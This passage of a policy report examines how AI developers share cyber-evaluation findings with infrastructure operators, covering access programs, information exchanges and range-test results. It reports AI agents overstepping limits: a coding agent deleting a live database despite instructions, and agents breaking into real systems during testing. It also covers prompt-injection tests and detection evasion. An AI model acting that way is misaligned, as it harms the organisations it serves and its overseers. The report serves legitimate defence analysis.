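On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* set out the terms of the best-documented program. Anthropic had decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it judged the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It instead gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The named partners included a bank but no utility or hospital.

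Anthropic gave partners up to $100 million in usage credits in total, after which they would pay for the model. It also donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It expected partners to search their code for flaws, test their own systems by attacking them, and examine finished programs without the source code. This last task could matter for industrial equipment, because electricity companies seldom have the source code for the controllers they buy.

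Organisations in power, water and health care joined Project Glasswing later, on 2 June, when Anthropic added about 150 partners from more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many were suppliers whose software other organisations depend on. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, far more than any rural water company serves.

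### What the program found and fixed

By 22 May, according to Anthropic, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 400 of them. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed in total.

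Its figures for open-source software are more complete. Anthropic's models produce a list of candidate flaws. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce a candidate, rates its severity, and writes a report for the people who maintain the software. Some maintainers prefer unchecked reports, which Anthropic sends them directly. Anthropic normally publishes a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a fix if that comes sooner.

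The May figures for reports and fixes below come from Anthropic's dashboard, which Coopersmith (2026) quoted to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026). All are the company's own counts.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
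| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one nearly tripled. Some of the unfixed flaws had been reported only recently, and maintainers may have made fixes that Anthropic didn't notice. But a fix in the source code helps a hospital only when it is installed there. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down.

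That backlog weakens the argument for a head start. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. If that held for Mythos Preview, attackers would have got a comparable model sometime between August and November. At the start of November, maintainers still had thousands of reports to deal with.

The quality of the reports is also in dispute. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates by November and judged 94.2% of them real. That figure includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. The firms also gave priority to the flaws that looked most serious, so the rate may be lower among the 31,590 candidates that nobody had reviewed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported a much worse experience at curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Its maintainer,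 Daniel Stenberg, had examined 34 of the 45 reports he received, and found that 19 described no vulnerability and 6 were of low severity. One project can't establish the overall rate, but rejecting 19 reports takes up a volunteer's time whatever that rate is.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws, compared with 629 on the company's dashboard. The dashboard also covers flaws whose details are still private, which may explain some of the gap. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, also noted that attackers were known to have exploited only two of the flaws credited to Anthropic. Its researcher took this as a sign that the findings matter less than the launch suggested. The low number could equally mean that defenders fixed the dangerous flaws before attackers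 could exploit them.

### What Anthropic promised to share

Anthropic's April commitments were conditional, and the company could keep all of them while telling a water utility very little. Partners would share information with each other "to the extent they're able". Within 90 days, Anthropic would report publicly on what it had learned, and on the fixes and improvements "that can be disclosed". It would also work with security organisations on recommendations that would "potentially include" standards for regulated industries.

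Anthropic published its first report after 45 days, half the time it had allowed itself. The report gave totals, a few examples and much the same advice on updates, logins and logs as AISI had given in April. Anthropic held back most details of the partners' findings until the fixes were widely installed.

For the first weeks, partners also had to keep their findings inside the program. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic relaxed this rule in May, so that partners could choose to tell regulators, industry bodies and the public, as long as they allowed time for fixes. Representative Josh Gottheimer had written to Anthropic that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about an urgent risk. His letter can't have prompted the change by itself, because Anthropic had begun informing partners the week before. Anthropic told The Star (*Anthropic to let partners share Mythos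 cybersecurity findings with others*, 2026) that partners had asked for the confidentiality. They had some reason to, since a company that admits to hundreds of unfixed flaws invites attacks.

Quartz reported that large banks passed findings on to community and regional banks that lacked access to the model. Supporters of the approach hope for this effect, but it depended on the large banks' goodwill. The new terms allow partners to warn others but don't require them to.

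Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. The public ledger partly addresses his concern about trust. For each listed flaw, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the written details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that it matches the published one. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the details include steps for reproducing the flaw, so outsiders can eventually check that it was real. They can't check flaws that Anthropic hasn't listed, and in November the ledger had 7,349 entries, compared with nearly 38,000 candidate flaws.

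### What system cards leave out

The ledger covers only software flaws. An operator also wants to know what an agent could do inside its network, and developers report tests of this mainly in system cards, the long documents they publish alongside new models. Of the four levels of detail, a system card usually gives headline results and some of the test conditions, such as how many attempts the model had. It may describe one run in a paragraph or two, but it rarely includes a run record or a list of the alarms the agent set off.

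Early access doesn't fill this gap. Anthropic's published terms for Glasswing include the model, credits and shared advice, but not run records from the company's own attack tests. A well-staffed partner can make up for that by running its own tests with the model, but a small hospital lacks the staff to do so.

### Daybreak and access to Astra

OpenAI's program, Daybreak, also controls who may use a model for security work. Its main parts include a vetting system called Trusted Access for Cyber and a scheme that lets security companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco build OpenAI's models into their own products, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

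OpenAI divided access into two tiers on 10 August 2026, in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*. Daybreak Blue, for most defenders, uses general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards adjusted for searching code for flaws, analysing malware, responding to attacks and checking that fixes work. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that this model can find unknown flaws and combine them into working attacks, and that it refuses fewer risky requests.

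Refusals by AI models hinder defenders. A security team often has to prove that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will agree to shut down a system, and a model with ordinary safeguards may treat a request for help with that proof as an attack. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had faced high refusal rates from the leading models.

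The new tiers came days after OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking ability, so defenders could start with a weaker specialised model before the stronger one was released. When OpenAI began rolling out Astra in September, it limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and planned to offer looser safeguards to more defenders through Daybreak. This order is sensible, but operators outside the test group had to prepare for a model they couldn't try.

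### Who gets in

The most common complaint about these programs is that companies choose the defenders. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Lobbying favours firms with the staff and contacts to do it.

Anthropic has since replaced much of this with an application process. Since 6 October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers:

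| Tier | Permitted work | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to test them | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

Glasswing members move to the top tier. Anthropic says that Defense Access suits most operators of critical infrastructure, and even an individual researcher with a paid account can apply for it. In principle, a small utility can get a strong model within days, but it has to meet security conditions that the utilities with the weakest defences are the least likely to meet. These conditions become stricter on 15 December 2026, when staff will need a login method that resists phishing.

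A managed service may suit these utilities better. A security firm runs the model on the utility's systems and delivers a report. The utility's staff don't need to know how to use the model, but the utility does need money to pay the firm and someone to carry out the repairs.

Foreign operators face a different problem, which is that Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. The October version of Anthropic's rules also lists two possible reasons for refusal: a country's legal environment and the risk that somebody could compel an organisation to hand over its access. Even the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, seems to have had to negotiate. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a report that ENISA had received access, while The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project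 Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* reported that the terms were apparently still under discussion.

Access to a model can also end suddenly. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that Anthropic's withdrawal of its Mythos and Fable models in June frustrated its cybersecurity customers. After such a withdrawal, defenders still have any written findings they received, but those who relied on the model have to find another.

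### A developer reporting on its own product

Developers have commercial reasons to make their results sound frightening. As The Decoder pointed out, Anthropic sells a code-scanning product, Claude Security, that protects against the kind of attack Glasswing warns about. Frightening results help to sell it. Security companies with early access can also build better products than competitors without it, so a developer's choice of partners can shift business from one firm to another.

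Some of the benefit reaches outsiders. Anyone can install an open-source fix, and in August Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for groups that help maintainers. The credits pay for Anthropic's own models, so they may also win the company customers, but they address the shortage of people to make repairs, which is the main bottleneck according to the company's figures.

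Self-reporting is a bigger problem for attack tests than for software flaws. A maintainer who receives a report of a flaw can try to reproduce it, as Stenberg did, and reject it if it isn't real, but an operator can't check a claim that an agent failed to break into a private test network. The developer may not know everything that happened in its tests either. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress wrote that the first of Anthropic's accidental break-ins during testing happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic says it began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The members also complained that Anthropic had withheld information they had asked for.

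### The risk of a wider circle

Developers reply to complaints about selection that every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Suppose each organisation has a 0.5% chance of leaking in a given month, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then

1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22% with 50 organisations, and 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63% with 200.

The 0.5% figure is only an illustration, and large organisations with many contractors may be riskier than small ones. Sharing with only a few organisations isn't safe either. The TechTrenches newsletter *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* claims that an unauthorised group got into Mythos through a contractor's access on the day the model was announced.

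The harm from a leak depends on what gets out. A developer can cancel a stolen login to a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall a leaked description of an unfixed flaw. Anthropic argues that the danger is greatest when people can direct the model themselves, and much lower when they receive only a specific product such as a suggested repair or a security alert. On that reasoning, a developer could let only a few people direct the model and still send repairs, alerts and test summaries to thousands of operators.

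Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. In April it suggested that an independent body of companies and public agencies might eventually take over large projects of this kind. Such a body could also decide which defenders to brief first, a decision that Anthropic and OpenAI now make largely on their own.

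## The case for a standing exchange between developers, government and operators

People outside Anthropic also support an independent body of that kind. They want a permanent exchange because a one-off briefing covers only one model and reaches only the people invited, and everyone has to start again when the next model arrives. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) compares the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June to a "pickup game" in which the government and the company invented the rules as they went along. Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, blames obstacles to sharing information and the lack of standard procedures.

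Briefings also go out of date quickly. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and the newer model typically completed Zero Energy in little more than a third of the time the older one took. A utility that had planned its staffing around the older model would soon need the newer result, but after a one-off briefing there may be no one responsible for sending it.

Supporters also want operators to send information back, so that tests resemble the attacks and failures that actually happen. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compares InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 hijacking tests, with its own catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed failures and weaknesses of AI agents. Every InjecAgent case starts with an attacker, and together the cases cover only three of the twelve parts of a system where the catalogue records problems. The catalogue also has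 92 cases in which an agent went wrong without any attacker. InjecAgent's narrow range suits its purpose of testing hijacking, but an operator who relied on it alone would miss many of the problems in the catalogue.

The same applies to attacking agents. Zero Energy had no industrial equipment, but the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report of November 2026, warns that attackers are already using AI to target industrial controllers. If a utility that saw such an attack could tell evaluators which route the intruder took, the evaluators could build that route into their next range.

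### What specialists ask for

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of demand. Its findings come from structured interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, and were refined at a workshop with participants from several sectors. Those consulted ranked possible projects by importance and by cost-effectiveness. Sharing information and incident reports came second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. It came sixth for cost-effectiveness, where an open library of security tools and guidance came first. The lower rank is plausible, since an exchange needs lawyers, vetted staff and members willing to admit their failures, while a library needs an editor and a website.

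Several of the paper's co-authors work for the private evaluator Irregular. They disclosed which recommendations could bring the company business and didn't list information sharing, so this ranking is less suspect than some of the others. But it records the opinions of a small group, and nobody in the study measured whether sharing had prevented an attack.

People who already run exchanges worry more about the quality of the information they share than the quantity. On a panel of retail, health and financial ISAC leaders (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026), Pam Lindemoen of the retail ISAC warned that members would lose trust if automation filled their inboxes with noise. John Denning of the financial ISAC said trust becomes valuable only when members act on it, so his organisation concentrates on advice they can implement.

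Denise Anderson, who heads the Health-ISAC, recalled that in the financial ISAC's early days, banks were reluctant to put their names to what they shared, which discouraged others. Once members could see who was sharing, they shared more. Her account suggests a drawback to the usual plan of making every report anonymous. An exchange could show members each other's names and remove them only from what it sends outside, although an operator that fears its regulator might still object.

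### Five designs

| Design | Who takes part | What they exchange | Who runs it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC | AI companies, federal agencies and infrastructure sectors | Threats to AI systems and threats that use AI | Homeland Security leads the plan; industry's role undecided in February 2026 | Planned |
| CISA's collaboration playbook | CISA, its partner companies and other agencies | Incidents and flaws involving AI systems | CISA | Guidance since January 2025 |
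| Frontier Model Forum exchange | Six large developers | Flaws in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities | An industry body | Operating |
| AI Threat Fusion Center | Developers and intelligence agencies | Classified threat data and findings about models | Government and companies jointly | Proposed |
| Alliance for Critical Infrastructure | Mostly large operators | Shared weaknesses, dependencies between sectors and lessons about recovery | Its members | Operating since February 2026 |

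None of them yet carries a test result all the way from an evaluator to a small operator. As planned, the AI-ISAC would come closest. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on Homeland Security, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director to set it up. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. AI companies would probably use it to compare threats and brief the government, which could then alert operators.

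In February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen called the plan for an AI information-sharing center "a pre-decisional memo" with several options and no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. The government doesn't appear to have launched the center since. Campus Technology's *U.S. AI Task Force Discusses Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026) reported on 30 November that the White House task force was still discussing how to share information. A private group in Florida has used the name AI-ISAC since October 2025, according to EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), but it isn't the one in the Action Plan.

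Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has instead proposed that the government designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency for its cybersecurity. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) notes that the designation would give the sector access to federal resources, but that choosing a lead agency could be difficult because Commerce and Treasury already have large roles in AI policy.

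Developers already have a working channel in the Frontier Model Forum's exchange. The Forum's *Progress Update* lists three kinds of material for it: flaws in models, including jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards); attempts to break into or manipulate models; and "capabilities of concern", such as skill at cyberattacks. The result of an attack test would fit in the third group. Members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, but the Forum doesn't say how many reports they have made or whether any led to a warning for operators. It plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models, and to build further channels with governments and others as needed.

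Hersman's fusion center would connect developers to the intelligence agencies. Companies would report suspicious patterns of use, high-risk prompts and findings about what their models can do, but not identifiable user logs. The agencies would tell companies what real adversaries are attempting, and the center would run classified tests based on that intelligence. She wants firewalls that stop officials from using a company's reports to punish it, and legal protection for companies that take part in good faith.

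The center would be of limited help to a power company, at least at first. Hersman would start with biological threats, because cyber defenders already have channels for unclassified information and she wants the center to complement the ISACs. She also expects the number of people with clearances to stay small, so the center would write less secret versions of its reports for wider distribution. That same step could delay a warning to a water utility when the government does the testing.

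Infrastructure operators started the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure. Its nine founders include JPMorgan Chase, AT&T and four energy companies, according to Utility Dive. Geller (2026) reported in *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* that it launched as some operators were losing faith in the federal government's willingness and ability to help them. By autumn it had nearly 50 member companies in six sectors, according to T&D World's *Cross-Industry Response*. Chief executives from six more sectors, including health care and food, joined on 25 November.

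The Alliance can deal with problems that cross sectors, such as a bank's dependence on a telephone network that depends on the grid. *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*, the Alliance's announcement in Business News This Week, describes a two-way channel with the ISACs and new guidance on AI-driven attacks. In the guidance, the Alliance asks executives which services they must protect first, how fast they can act on a serious weakness, whether they have proved they can recover, and who is responsible for the remaining risk. The Alliance says it expects to add small companies too. Until it does, a rural water utility will depend on large members and ISACs to pass on what they learn.

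Who runs an exchange affects which companies will share information with it. The communications industry already had an ISAC, but CISA housed it. In May 2026 eight large companies, including AT&T, Verizon and Comcast, announced a private one, according to BriefGlance's *Telecom Giants Unite, Form C2 ISAC to Fight AI-Powered Cyber Threats* (2026). TeleInfoToday (2026) reported that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against telephone networks, had convinced the industry that companies needed to work with each other directly. Members may speak more frankly in a private exchange, but it can't give them classified intelligence unless an agency agrees to supply it.

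### How CISA's playbook works

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) sets out the most detailed procedure of the five. It is voluntary, and it runs through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's existing partnership with companies and other governments. A report goes through roughly these steps:

1. A company emails CISA or fills in a web form. A checklist asks what happened, how the company detected it, which model and version it involved, which outside systems the model could reach, and what the company has done in response. CISA accepts incomplete reports.
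2. CISA sorts and checks the report, combines it with others, removes identifying details and adds what it knows from elsewhere. It may ask partners to help with the analysis.
3. CISA passes the result to companies, agencies, state and local governments or foreign partners, within the limits of the report's Traffic Light Protocol label.
4. CISA and its partners act on it, for example by notifying victims, sharing ways to detect the attack or disrupting the attacker's servers.

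The checklist suits an attack or a software flaw better than a test result. Partners use it to state whether their information concerns an incident, an attempted attack, scanning, suspicious activity or a vulnerability. If an evaluator finds that an agent can cross a utility's network using only badly stored passwords, nobody has attacked the utility and no software maker has anything to fix. The evaluator could still send the finding to CISA, which also invites partners in the playbook to share trends and assessments in advance, but the checklist has no questions about the number of runs, the token budget or whether safeguards were on. CISA could add those questions without creating a new organisation.

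### Harm that happened and capability that somebody demonstrated

If test results and real attacks pass through the same exchange, its members need to tell them apart. Kumar and colleagues mark a case as realized harm only if a real party suffered a real consequence. Otherwise they call it a demonstrated capability, even if somebody proved it on a product that customers use.

Two cases from the summer of 2025 illustrate the difference between realized harm and a demonstrated attack. A coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database after people had repeatedly told it not to change anything, which was realized harm. Researchers also showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data. The paper's title calls this a "real-world exploit", but the registry lists it as demonstrated because nobody had documented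 harm to a customer.

The registry separately records how each case came to light, because a test can also harm someone. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real victim, during an evaluation. An exchange that filed every case from a laboratory under "demonstrated" would misclassify that break-in.

Mixing the two kinds of case can produce misleading statistics:

| How the case came to light | Cases | Cases with realized harm |
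|---|---|---|
| Attacks seen in the wild, and failures with no attacker | 202 | 179 (89%) |
| Flaws reported by their finders, and research demonstrations | 285 | 5 (2%) |
| All cases | 487 | 184 (38%) |

The 38% mainly reflects how many cases of each kind the registry happened to collect. Suppose an exchange with these 487 cases added 500 test results in a year, none involving harm, and received no new reports of attacks. The share with realized harm would fall from 38% to about 19%, and a utility's board might conclude that the danger had halved, although the world had become no safer.

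The registry also cannot show how often agents fail, because it contains only what people disclosed and nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble. The proportion of harmful cases depends heavily on which sources are included. Among the 336 cases in which a generative AI system itself took the action, 24% involved realized harm, but the share rises to 40% without the ten largest sources. An exchange could better estimate the failure rate if its members reported how many agents they run as well as how many went wrong.

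An operator's response depends on whether a finding is labelled realized harm or demonstrated capability. If a similar company has been harmed, the operator has reason to search its own logs today, because the same attacker may already be in its systems. A demonstrated capability is a reason to check defences and perhaps add an alarm.

### An illustration of one finding's journey

This example and its numbers are invented. An evaluator tests an agent on a range that imitates a medium-sized electricity company. In 9 of 12 runs, the agent steals the password to an account that an outside contractor uses for remote maintenance. It then uses the account to reach a workstation that can send commands to switching equipment. The evaluator sends the run records to the exchange, labelled as a demonstrated capability with no known harm.

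An analyst at the exchange removes the agent's commands. She keeps the type of account, the order of the steps, the traces each step left in the logs, and the test conditions. She then searches earlier reports from operators and finds that two utilities have seen unexplained logins to similar accounts. Her one-page notice to the electricity ISAC lists those logins separately as unconfirmed, so that nobody mistakes the test for an attack.

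The ISAC's staff know that many members need these accounts to repair equipment after storms, so they recommend an alarm rather than shutting the accounts down. At one utility, an engineer writes a detection rule that makes the monitoring software raise an alert whenever the contractor's account connects to the workstation outside a booked visit.

The engineer tries the rule on the previous month's logs and gets 40 alerts, 38 of them because the contractor's staff finished late. The other two came from an unbooked emergency repair. If 500 similar utilities had installed the same rule, their staff would have had to check 20,000 false alarms a month. She allows two extra hours after each visit, which leaves only the two alerts from the emergency repair. When the utility's own testers imitate the attack at night, the revised rule catches them.

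She sends this to the ISAC, which removes the utility's name and passes it to the evaluator through the exchange. The evaluator adds the revised rule to the range and runs the agent 12 more times. The rule raises an alert in 10 runs, but in the other two the agent connects during the extra two hours. The exchange updates its notice to recommend that the contractor also confirm when each visit has ended. The evaluator had no way to know about the late finishes until the engineer reported them, and she couldn't have afforded to run 12 attacks by an advanced agent herself.

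### Would it duplicate the ISACs?

Some people who work in threat sharing think a new body is unnecessary. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the information technology industry's ISAC (IT-ISAC), argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that phishing, another such tool, has no ISAC of its own. According to the paper, each sector's ISAC knows how a threat affects its own members, and ISACs already share with one another through a national council. The government also has trusted ways of sending them sensitive intelligence, so nothing prevents it from sharing what it knows about AI threats now. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, agrees that building on existing channels would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions, though the Forum he directs runs one of those channels.

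The argument is convincing when applied to operators. A small utility doesn't have the staff for another membership, set of alerts and monthly call. Plenty of bodies also exist already. The hospital association AHA (2026) reported that CISA added another in July 2026, ANCHOR-CI, through which officials and operators advise the government and share good practice.

It is less convincing about the evaluators. ISACs developed around reports of attacks on their members, but an evaluator is reporting a test, not an attack on itself. Somebody has to turn the record of a test run into a notice, check it against real attacks and make sure that replies reach the people who design the tests. If the channels are as open as IT-ISAC describes and operators still receive little more than general guidance, either nobody has that job or those who hold the results don't want to share them. A new body could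 take on the job, but it would do little to make those who hold the results more willing to share them.

A small team could prepare notices from test results and give them to the existing ISACs, which would adapt them and collect the replies, so operators wouldn't need to join a new organisation. The team could sit in CISA, in the planned AI-ISAC or at the National Council of ISACs, which was considering a cross-sector working group on AI, though mainly to discuss how ISACs should use the technology. The government could try this for a year and count how many notices the ISACs passed on, how many operators replied, and how often evaluators changed a test as a result. If those numbers were good, there would be little reason to create a larger institution.

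Any version of the exchange depends on evaluators having results they are free to share. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent leader and had a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth that of its British counterpart, AISI. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. CAISI could still send findings to an exchange privately, but operators might then wonder whether anyone had softened them. Operators could compare those findings with results from AISI and private evaluators.

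## Whether results from simulated networks predict attacks on real ones

Even if AISI, CAISI and the private evaluators all agreed about a model, their findings might hold only for simulated networks. All four proposals for sharing results assume that an agent that can break into a simulated network could also break into a real hospital or utility. Evaluators can rerun a simulated attack as often as they like and record everything. Nobody can do that with a real attack, so evidence from real attacks is less complete, though more realistic.

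### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The weakly defended company network in The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four sections, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI reported these results in April and May 2026:

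| Model | Complete runs of The Last Ones | Complete runs of Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 in the first report, 3 of 10 in May | None in the first report |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten runs are too few to rank models that are this close. If two equally good models completed nine of their 20 runs between them, luck alone would produce a split of 6 to 3 or wider about 37% of the time. The average number of steps completed is a better measure because it also counts the steps completed in failed runs. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

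Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* noted that no model had completed Cooling Tower when AISI first tested GPT-5.5. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed it within weeks. An electricity company that had taken the earlier failures as a sign of safety would soon have had to reconsider.

Success on one range also doesn't guarantee success on another. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly completed The Last Ones, according to The Decoder, but it later failed every run of the better defended Zero Energy. An easy range can show that a model is weak, but once several models nearly finish it, their scores are little help in judging which of them could beat a harder network.

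Smaller tests can also be misleading. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on AISI's expert-level tasks (71.4% against 68.6%), but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, considers the April version of Mythos Preview much better at developing exploits (working attacks on software flaws). Epoch says the models scored close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare them, which hid the difference.

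Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put several in order or recover from their own mistakes. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk. But tests that miss these failures seem to overstate it, at least for anyone who assumes a model can combine all the skills it has shown.

None of these tests had people defending the network. AISI acknowledged in May that its results therefore don't show how the models would perform against defended, real-world systems.

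### Irregular's test of GPT-6 Astra

Irregular moved closer to real conditions in another way, by testing agents on real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, describes a set of 226 challenges called FrontierCyber. Each gives the model a security goal to reach on current, off-the-shelf software or hardware, with no planted flaw. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. By Irregular's own predictions of difficulty, the success rates were:

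| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worst on the Easy ones. Specialists evidently struggle to predict which tasks will be difficult for an agent. AISI had the same problem with Zero Energy, which was beaten earlier than it had forecast. An operator should therefore be cautious about assuming that its own network is safer because it looks harder to attack than the one in a test.

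GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system, a common browser and an up-to-date phone. These flaws are better evidence of real-world danger than success on a simulated network, because attackers could use them against anyone who runs the products. But Irregular tested the browser with its sandbox, a protective barrier around the code that web pages run, turned off. A real attacker would normally need a second flaw to take over the browser.

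Irregular concluded that the capabilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Yet the same model got through Zero Energy's hardened network in every completed run. There are at least three ways both findings could be true.

The targets were different. Irregular doesn't define "fully hardened", though the unsolved Elite challenges may be part of what it meant. Getting into one very well-made product may require a flaw that nobody has found before. A company network contains many products, accounts and connections, and an intruder needs only one working combination. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of Irregular's own simulations of network attacks, which fits this explanation.

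The agents may also have started with different access. In Zero Energy, the router error let agents reach internal servers immediately. An agent that has to get past a product's outer defences first has a harder job, even if the machines behind those defences are equally secure.

GPT-6 Astra's median run in Zero Energy took 42.6 hours. Irregular didn't publish the time or token limits for its own tests. If it stopped its agents after a few hours, some that failed might have succeeded with more time. Anyone comparing the two results needs to know those limits to judge whether real networks are safer than AISI's result suggests.

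Irregular's most reassuring result is that GPT-6 Astra scored barely higher than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection, 52% against 51%, even though the two models got opposite results in Zero Energy. If agents are getting much better at finding a way in but no better at hiding, then ranges without a security team exaggerate how much more dangerous agents have become to a network that has one. The evidence for this is thin, because evasion is one of three categories in a set of only 22 challenges.

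### Attack plans for water and power systems

An AI agent that can attack a water company's office computers may not be able to attack its pumps. Frenos, a company that sells security assessments of industrial networks, studied this problem in October 2026. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that Frenos gave 10 models 16,980 tests. Of these, 13,884 required a single decision, 2,520 required a complete attack plan, and 576 were simulated runs.

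Three leading commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model did so in 36.2% and the best American one in 5.2%. The article links the difference to gaps in safeguards, but the simpler explanation is that the open-weight models were less skilled. Weaker safeguards should make an open-weight model more willing to write such a plan, which would raise its score. AISI also found that safeguards hardly hindered the two open-weight models it tested on other cyber tasks.

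The headline figure of about 90% is the share of plans that Frenos judged workable, not the share of attacks that succeeded. Frenos gave the models information about the target that a real attacker would have to collect. It found that some plans left out essential steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have. It also stressed that the study didn't show AI finding targets or carrying out attacks without human direction.

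An attack plan can fail even when each step is likely to work. Suppose a plan has seven steps, as Cooling Tower does, and each has an independent 90% chance of working. If the agent gets only one try at each step, the whole plan works about 48% of the time (0.9⁷). A capable agent would retry failed steps, which raises its chances, but each extra attempt gives the operator another opportunity to notice the attack.

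Frenos has a commercial reason to publish alarming results. It also didn't name the models, which is the bigger problem here because other people can't check whether the models that write the best plans also get furthest in Cooling Tower.

### What investigators could see in real attacks

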